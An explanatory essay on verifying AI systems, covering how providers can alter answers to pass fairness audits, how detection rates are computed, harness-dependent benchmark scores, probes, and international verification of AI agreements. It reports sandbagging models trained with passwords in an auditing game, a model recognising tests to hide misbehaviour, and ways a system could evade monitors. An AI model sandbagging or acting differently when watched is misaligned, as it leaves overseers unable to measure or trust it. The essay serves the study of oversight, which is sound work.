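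Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

If so, the library's answers were true, unlike Volkswagen's test readings. The searches still became poor evidence about scams in general, because Meta had cleaned up the part of its platforms that they covered. Regulators could not tell a platform with few scams from one with few scams under the popular keywords. Searches with unusual or secret keywords might have separated the two. A company might prefer the narrower clean-up because of cost. According to the documents, Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced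 a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam advertisements broke EU law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). That finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, not the library searches.

### Two altered answers out of 400

The Ad Library case is one of the motives for a new type of audit that Godinot and another group of colleagues proposed in August 2026. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, first calculate how little a provider has to change to pass an ordinary audit. If d is the true gap on the audited questions, ε the largest gap the rule allows, and n_min the number of questions about the smaller group, the provider must alter at least

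(d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up.

Suppose an auditor asks a lender about 200 men and 200 women, and the rule allows their approval rates to differ by at most 10 percentage points. The lender's software approves 120 of the men (60%) and 98 of the women (49%), a gap of 11 points, so the lender should fail. Each additional approval raises the women's rate by half a point, so the lender can pass by changing two refusals to approvals. If only 40 of the 400 questions had been about women, changing one answer would have been enough to hide the same one-point excess.

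The auditor may catch this by including some questions to which it already knows the system's real answer, for instance because it has asked them through the public website. The chance that at least one of these check questions exposes the manipulation is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers that the provider altered, k is the number of check questions, and q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check question from the others. With q = 1, m = 2, n = 400 and k = 20, the chance is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. The table gives the result for other cases, still with 400 balanced questions and q = 1:

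| Excess gap to hide | Answers altered | 5 check questions | 20 check questions | 50 check questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 8 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 23% | 64% | 92% |

An ordinary audit is therefore fairly good at detecting a provider that is far over the limit but poor at detecting one that is slightly over. Slight excesses are also hard to measure accurately, since an estimate from a random sample of this size is often off by several percentage points.

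### Secret knowledge of the right answers

An auditor can also compare a provider's answers with independent evidence of the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has collected examples with known correct answers. A provider that alters its answers to look fair will usually make them less accurate. The auditor flags the provider if its answers differ from the known ones more often than a reasonable model's would.

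This works only if the examples are secret. A provider that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can choose one that is also fair, so a public dataset offers no protection.

The method also requires a task on which good models make few mistakes. In simulated audits of models that judged photographs of celebrities or predicted from census data whether people had a job, providers could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of questions rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide fell to zero in one setting, where models judged whether a person was smiling. In the other three settings, some unfairness stayed hidden even in the largest audits. Honest models were wrong on roughly 10% to 20% of questions, depending on the task and the model, so a provider could pass off some of its altered answers as ordinary errors.

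Even an easy task doesn't help the auditor if the correct answers already give both groups the same rate. Making the provider's answers fair then doesn't move them further from the correct ones, so the auditor learns nothing by comparing the two.

### A second source of answers

The two-source audit that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose compares what the provider tells the auditor with what it tells everyone else, for example on its public website, so the auditor doesn't need to know the right answers. Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and its public site during the 2024 European elections.

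If the auditor can match the two sources perfectly, a single contradiction exposes the provider. Usually the match is imperfect. For instance, a recruitment service's audit connection may list each applicant's gender, while the public form contains only a name. The auditor then has to guess gender from first names, and wrong guesses will produce some contradictions. The auditor works out how many contradictions to expect from an honest provider and raises an alarm only if there are clearly more.

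In a simulation, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes gave women a positive result 24% as often as men, below the legal minimum of 80%. To appear to meet the minimum, the provider had to change about 32% of women's negative results to positive. An auditor who guessed gender with 94.2% accuracy and checked 127 of 750 questions against the second source detected the changes 70% of the time. More checks would raise the detection rate but leave fewer questions for measuring the gap between men and women.

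The method assumes the provider doesn't manipulate the second source. A provider that recognises the auditor on its public website can send altered answers there too, so auditors need to look like ordinary users. They must also estimate the error rate of their matching from independent data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the provider can influence this estimate, it can make the expected number of errors large enough to hide its manipulation.

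Mahran reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that might mislead an auditor. If a system controls one channel, and the auditor checks it against channels that the system can't affect, the system can hide only what all the other channels miss. An auditor can add an independent channel by using an activity log that the model cannot edit, but not by asking the model to explain its answer, because the model writes the explanation too.

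### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

If a provider must answer many questions without knowing which ones the auditor will check, it cannot concentrate its changes on those. In the audit that Godinot and colleagues designed in 2026, the provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing to the database's owner which ones were read. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit. A lookup in a 128 MiB database takes about 0.03 seconds.

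In the lending example, suppose the auditor draws the 400 questions at random from 2,000 candidate questions, half about men and half about women, with the same gap of 0.11. Changing 10 answers would reduce the gap across all 2,000 to 0.10, but the gap in the auditor's selection might be larger or smaller, so the lender would pass only about half the time. To pass about 97% of the time, it could alter 110 answers, which would remove the gap completely. With 20 check questions, the auditor would then detect the manipulation 68% of the time, compared with 10% in the ordinary audit. A lender willing to fail about half the time could still alter only 10 answers and keep the risk of detection at 10%.

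Godinot and colleagues estimated detection rates for three datasets by applying their formulas to a provider that tries to hide half of its gap. With 20 check questions, some of the results were:

| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending predictions, race | 37% | 60% |
| Reoffending predictions, gender | 21% | 37% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 9% | 17% |
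| Hate speech, language | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubled detection where it was already low. The doubling partly reflects the set-up, in which the allowed gap was half of the original one. The numbers of altered answers match those of a provider that removes the whole gap instead of half, and a stricter or looser limit would give a different ratio. Detection stayed very low for the hate-speech data, where the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates.

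The method requires a regulator that can compel a provider to answer thousands of questions, and a candidate set that resembles real use. The provider knows the whole candidate set, so it can still treat those questions differently from all others. A stronger design would have the provider run its model on encrypted questions it could not read, but this is still too slow and expensive for most models.

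The three remedies rest on different assumptions, and an auditor can combine them:

| Remedy | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret right answers | The task has right answers, and good models rarely miss them | The provider learns the answers, or the task is hard |
| Second source | The provider can't recognise the auditor there | The provider manipulates both sources |
| Hidden questions | The provider must answer a large, realistic set | The system behaves differently outside the set |

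### Does Rice's theorem rule out verification?

Some writers argue that no audit could ever verify an advanced AI system, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from this that nobody can decide whether an AI system is aligned (pursues the goals its designers intend) if the system can run any program.

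Rice's result holds because a program may run for ever. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program will ever print "attack". To any program that never prints "attack", we add a final instruction to print it once the program has finished. The new program then prints "attack" exactly when the original finishes. The procedure could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

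The theorem applies to a procedure that has to work for every program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and engineers do prove such things about real software. They can also write a program to make the proof easier.

A neural network with fixed weights is much simpler than a program in general. It accepts inputs up to a fixed length and calculates each output in a known number of steps, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could run it on every possible input and check every output. Whether it has a given property is therefore decidable, if the property is defined precisely enough to check.

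There are too many possible prompts for an auditor to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. An auditor with white-box access can sometimes reason about the weights instead, but this is also hard. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper adds that such results do not make every property of every system hard to verify.

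Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that can write and run its own programs and store unlimited notes. But real agents have limited memory, and their operators can limit how long they run. These limits make the question decidable again, although there are even more cases to check than for the network alone.

An auditor who accepts less than certainty needs far fewer questions. If a system answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a single unacceptable answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. This assumes that the provider did not treat the auditor's questions differently. The test is also poor at detecting rare failures, since a system that fails on one question in a million would pass it 99.7% of the time.

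## What test scores and access to a model's insides show about capability

An auditor can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use by asking it random questions, but a regulator who wants to restrict a dangerous ability needs to know what the system can do at its best. A test score is the most direct sign of this, because a system normally gets a high score by doing the task or one much like it. If the questions are secret, a developer will find it hard to get a high score for a system that lacks the ability, but any developer can get a low score, even for a system that has it.

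Success on a test is stronger evidence about capability than failure. A system that completes a task can do it, unless it was lucky or had seen the answers in training. When a system fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Capability elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance, so that a failure is unlikely to be due to how it was tested.

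Let s(h) be a system's score under setup h, meaning one combination of instructions, tools and settings. Its capability on the test is the highest score that any setup would produce:

C = max s(h), taken over all setups h

Each setup the testers try gives a lower bound on C, because s(h) can't exceed C. For an upper bound, they need evidence that no untried setup would do much better. The lower bound is enough for a rule that restricts models with high scores, but exempting models with low scores requires an upper bound.

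### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

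ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in a report on an earlier model. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The choice of setup affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did:

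| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points above its best result on the standard setup. The adapted runs were also cheaper, so a large testing budget does not prove that the testers found the best setup.

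A law that covered every model scoring at least 80% would cover GPT-6.2 Astra if the testers used the adapted setup and exempt it if they used the standard one, although the weights are the same. Adding a fixed margin to every score would not solve this, because the gap differs between models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose almost fivefold, from 7.8% to 38.3%, when OpenAI changed two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score is only 1.4 times its lower one. The change in settings also put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%.

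François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. This is a sensible line for comparing models, because when a setup contains part of the solution, the score reflects its author's skill as well as the model's. A regulator may have to consider specialised setups too, since a criminal group or a foreign state can build one for its own purpose, and what matters then is what the model and the setup can do together.

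### Crash tests and causal theories

A score describes performance on the test, whereas a regulator also wants to know how the system will perform later. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that testing cannot support this step for deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Their argument has four steps:

1. Regulators of cars and drugs test a few cases and draw conclusions about many others.
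2. They can do this because a causal theory connects the cases. Force is mass times acceleration (F = m × a), so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h.
3. Nobody has such a theory for a deep learning model. It learns whatever patterns in its training data prove useful, and researchers cannot tell which ones it relies on.
4. Good results on a benchmark of any size therefore do not show how the model will behave on new inputs.

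In one example, a regulator tests a talking toy that should refuse children's dangerous requests. The test has six requests. The three dangerous ones all happen to contain the word "help", and the three safe ones do not. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" passes the test, but it will answer a dangerous request without that word. Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Some tended to answer "yes" to any question that contained "Do you see a".

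The fourth step goes too far. If the regulator randomly sampled several thousand of children's real requests, many harmless ones would contain "help", and the toy would refuse them all. The regulator would discover the problem without any theory of how the toy works.

Regulators in other fields accept statistical evidence of this kind. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. They argue that regulation needs only the best causal theory available, and that deep learning, unlike medicine, has none. But useful testing can come before theory. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood how, and that thermodynamics grew out of the effort to explain them.

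Random sampling supports conclusions only about use that resembles the sample. Suppose the toy mishandles one in 100 indirectly worded requests and one in 10,000 of all others. If 1% of the test requests are indirect, it fails on about 2 requests in 10,000. If children then discover that indirect wording works and half of their requests become indirect, it fails on about 50 in 10,000, a 25-fold increase with no change to the toy. With a causal theory, the testers would have known beforehand that wording mattered.

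This limit matters most when somebody is looking for failures. People search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, whereas nobody in a car crash is searching for the one speed at which the seat belt breaks. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for every decision in high-risk uses and clear warnings to users in low-risk ones. The case for human approval is good where attackers are likely, but weaker for a steady task with known users, where the operator can keep checking samples of the model's output after release.

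The argument also barely weakens the evidence from tests that find a dangerous ability. If a model has broken into a well-defended practice network, it has the ability, whatever mechanism produced it. Results are harder to interpret when a model fails, because failure on the tested networks is weak evidence about how it would do on others.

### When a result carries over

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a way to judge how far a result extends. It begins with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined before a certain date was green. These observations fit the claim that emeralds are green, but they also fit the claim that emeralds are "grue", which means green if first examined before that date and blue if not. The two claims predict different colors for the next emerald examined.

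Test scores have the same ambiguity. A high score on legal questions fits the claim that a model reasons well about law, and also the claim that it recognises questions from familiar sources. More questions from those sources will not separate the two, so Stanovsky and colleagues are right that size alone is not enough. Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can help:

- tests on cases drawn from the intended use
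- deliberate changes to features that might affect the result
- background knowledge about which differences matter
- repetition with new kinds of question, other systems, other places or later dates

A causal theory would belong to the third kind. It would be valuable, but regulators could still rely on the other three.

Most arguments about AI systems also involve several steps, from a benchmark to a product, from the product to work that people have checked, and from there to consequences. Reynolds writes the problem as

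Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two steps of inference, and Warr means that the evidence for a step is good enough for its purpose. The formula means that good evidence for each step separately does not guarantee good evidence for the two in sequence. The second step has to start with the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period that the first ends with, or somebody has to supply evidence that connects the two.

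Sellers of legal research software advertised it as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because of how they had built it. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

The following invented example compares two studies that a developer might offer as proof that a model will not help criminals break into networks:

| | Laboratory test | Study of the released service |
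|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model with filters and tools |
| Population | 100 practice networks | Requests from paying customers |
| Conditions | No defenders, four hours per attempt | Staff review suspicious accounts |
| Outcome | Networks broken into | Accounts closed for misuse |
| Period | Before release | First three months after release |

Even if both studies were sound and both results were low, a regulator could not learn from them how many real networks a skilled criminal could break into with the model's help, because neither study measures or predicts that. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its answers in the laboratory would then be a poor guide to the released service.

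### What internal access adds

With white-box access, an auditor can also read a model's internal activity and alter it. The simplest reading tool is a linear probe. At each point in its work, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers collect examples of h from honest and deceptive answers, and calculate a list of weights w and a constant b that best separate them. The probe then flags any new activity for which

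w · h + b > 0

where w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The probe can raise an alarm even when the answer itself looks innocent.

In one audit, altering a model's internal activity exposed misbehaviour that the tests had otherwise missed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Anthropic's existing tests found its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model misbehaving 0% of the time, but the model had become much better at recognising the tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues say that this only partly removed the problem, so the true rate may have been higher.

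### A blind exercise

Success in one audit doesn't show how often such methods work, because the auditors had no answer key to compare their findings with. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams of three or four people.

The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on some tests than they could. The red team had trained them to perform fully only when the prompt contained a password, so a referee could use the password to confirm that the ability was there. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on one or more tests. The other three models hid nothing, but the red team had given them odd, harmless habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging,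 and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. It could also compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

| Stage | Methods allowed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with simpler models | Reading answers and varying the prompts | 40 person-hours | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagger |
| Final, first phase | The same, plus probes of internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
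| Final, second phase | Further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In the first phase, the blue team wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers. Calling every model honest would have got three out of five right. Black-box methods did worst, because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well and the honest models' habits looked suspicious. In theory, no amount of questioning can expose an exact imitation, and in this exercise questioning failed even against a fairly good one.

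The probes gave better evidence, but the team could not use it well because it had no reliable way to tell which readings to trust. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms about odd behavior in the honest models.

Further training was the most effective method. After training on one correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. This exposed the sandbagger that the team had missed in the first phase. Training on examples from other tests did not work. Further training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

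Those false alarms may not matter to a regulator that needs to know only what a model can do, not whether it was hiding the ability. The regulator can have every model trained briefly on the test and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. One example is unlikely to teach a model a difficult skill from nothing, so most of the increase should reflect ability it already had.

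The method requires permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on. Nobody will want to write that answer for some dangerous tasks, and few people could write it for the hardest ones. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover in models trained with a password than in a model that came to sandbag some other way. All their tests had clear right answers, and ten models and one auditing team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

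### Different mechanisms for the same function

A probe looks for an internal signature, and that signature can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Swapping or rescaling a network's hidden units is the simplest case, but two networks can also reach the same answer by different calculations. Consider two small networks that each report the larger of two numbers, a and b. Each has a single hidden unit:

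| Network | Calculation | Hidden unit for a = 7, b = 3 | Hidden unit for a = 3, b = 7 | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | b + max(0, a − b) | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Second | a + max(0, b − a) | 0 | 4 | 7 |

No user could tell the two networks apart, but an active hidden unit means that a is larger in the first network and the opposite in the second. An auditor who had studied only the first network might conclude that an active unit always means that a is larger. Anyone who used that signature to monitor the second network would be wrong every time the two numbers differed.

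Large models allow far more alternative mechanisms, and ordinary retraining could replace one with another without anybody intending it. An auditor therefore has to recheck a probe on each new version of a model. For the same reason, a law should not name a particular internal pattern as the mark of a dangerous ability. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, some kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that nobody could feasibly find, even by examining all the weights.

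Researchers can also disagree about how a single model works. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction for general readers, describes attempts to map the concepts that combinations of neurons represent. Teams mapping the same model reported different results. A combination that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors based on these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

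Models may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence for such tangled representations. In a preliminary study of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting their positive and negative activity separately. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* calls this an important update but rejects the idea that researchers will soon solve interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Even if the estimate is right, an auditor would still have to work out what many thousands of neurons can do together.

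### Interpretability in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus from a full account of how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. Anthropic needs to explain specific incidents, such as attacks by models on real computer systems, which often requires knowing what the model was computing when it acted. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

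Researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's internal activity, but they have had more success translating it into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to do this. The first turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the second generates a reconstruction of that activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a reconstruction close to the original, so a description that omits something important tends to score badly.

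The tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, though they became more informative as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. They also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool indicated in 10 of 16 evaluations that the model recognised the test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them this hardly ever appeared in the model's written reasoning. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

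Anthropic now bases some monitors of its deployed systems on tools of this kind. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor can use them to find a suspicious pattern and then confirm it by other means, but finding nothing suspicious is still weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Outside auditors are also starting to get the access that these methods need. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will receive model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) and training data where their work requires it. Goodfire, one of the four, will examine the models' internal activity.

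## How much the inspected party must reveal

Developers have reason to be careful about letting outsiders study a model's weights, because an assessor with that access could also leak them. Governments have the same worry about weapons inspections. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets unrelated to the rule, so the inspected party tries to restrict it.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley, who retold the episode in War on the Rocks in August 2026 as a lesson for AI, explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. Both numbers reflected political judgements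 about how much uncertainty each government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

The value of an inspection depends on how many suspicious events inspectors have to choose from. Suppose 100 tremors a year look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 3% chance of finding the test with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If better instruments show that 90 of the tremors are earthquakes, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. The better instruments would then raise the chance of detection far more than four extra visits would, and would reveal little else about the country.

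### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare weapons technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how differently soldiers and civilians develop and deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and ordinary industry use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets from what they see when integration is high.

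| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Missile silos: agreements with little need for inspections | Warships: agreements that limit inspections or do without them |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology: a ban without a verification system |

Long-range missiles did not always belong in the top left of this table. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and satellites were enough to verify SALT II. Satellites had also improved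 by then, and both governments had stronger reasons to agree. But in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts attributed their new confidence to visible differences between the two kinds of rocket.

Inspection threatens trade secrets most in biotechnology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors would have to examine the process itself to find out which. That process may be a company's most valuable secret. This concern helped defeat the attempt to create a standing system of international verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has none. Daley notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed.

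Nuclear fuel plants are also ambiguous, because the same equipment can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Governments still let the IAEA inspect them. The nuclear industry is fairly separate from everything else, so inspecting it reveals little about a country's other forces or factories. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security concern.

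Daley places AI data centres "uneasily between" silos and biotechnology. A data centre is large, fixed and hard to hide, like a silo, and its chips come from a small number of suppliers. But the work inside is more like fermentation, since the same chips may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the same position as biotechnology, because its purpose is hidden in software and so many other technologies will depend on it.

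How much a data centre's operator must reveal depends on the rule. A limit on the number of chips at a site is closer to a limit on warships, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips do, though they may see other sensitive things on the way in. A limit on the size of training runs requires some information about how the chips are used. A rule about how a model will behave is closest to biotechnology, because inspectors would have to study the model itself. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) contrasts AI with the missiles that inspectors told apart by their neutrons, and finds no comparable physical signal for AI. That is right about behaviour, since nothing outside a data centre indicates whether a model would refuse an unlawful order, but too pessimistic about training, which inspectors can often detect with a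 power meter.

### When better analysis reveals more

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The answers would also indicate how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

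Better seismology would have eased this problem in 1963, but Daley argues that better analysis makes one part of it worse for AI. Software that is good at detecting a forbidden training run is also good for inferring other things from the same data. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The reports might reveal when its next model is due if they are combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. The inspected country also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with software available in ten years.

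Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected party should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI data centres when the opponent is a state. The claim about unwanted disclosure is also untested, because no one has measured how much a rival could learn from realistic compliance reports.

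Keeping the output small partly protects the inspected party. A site that answers a single yes-or-no question every two weeks discloses at most 26 bits of information a year, one per answer, and no future software can extract more than that from the answers themselves. An hourly power reading with 1,000 possible values could disclose about 87,000 bits a year. The number of bits does not measure the damage, because a rival can combine even a small output with other evidence.

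### How much certainty to demand

A government that wants less uncertainty has to ask for more access, which makes the other side more likely to refuse. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find this difficult when the stakes are high. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and governments could have the same lasting fear that a rival will reach some AI threshold first.

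Panda and McKeon add that although technology has limited nuclear verification, the main obstacles have been political. The same seems to be true of AI. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither includes any means of verification or enforcement.

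As with fines for removing a label, the threat of punishment deters cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If the gain is worth 10 and the penalty is 50, a detection rate just above 20% is enough to deter cheating. This supports Panda and McKeon, since a system far from perfect can still deter. But if a secret training run could bring a permanent lead worth 1,000, even certain detection would not deter it unless the penalty were equally large or the other side could stop the run in time. Daley accepts that a country expecting such a lead would find his imagined agreement unattractive.

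### Six layers of verification

Engineers have proposed several ways to get more assurance from less disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, sets out the broadest plan, with six largely independent layers of verification. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The verifier must establish that the operator described its declared work accurately, that the models involved have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist.

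| Layer | What it reveals | What it assumes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip did | Chips resist tampering, and nobody corrupted the supply chain | Some features exist, but with severe security problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that the chips exchange | Both sides have vetted the taps | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
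| Sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power use and similar readings, and selected work | A secure place to re-run the work, and good predictions of its power use | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Somebody who knows of a violation is willing to speak | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to inspectors' questions | Accomplices cannot lie convincingly | Nearly ready |
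| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can collect | Agencies can find the evidence, and others will believe it | In use |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and punishes informers. The three that rely on devices could provide stronger evidence, though Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

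In the first two layers, devices handle extremely sensitive data, including the model itself. Trusted equipment would analyse the data confidentially and release only the result. This shifts the risk from the inspector to the equipment, so both sides have to be sure that it contains no hidden way to send data out. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power, for example if the same device could shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

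### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can check a company's account of its work by repeating some of the work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which each data centre records what its chips did. The verifier picks some entries and reruns the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier learns that the entry was true without seeing the code or data. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

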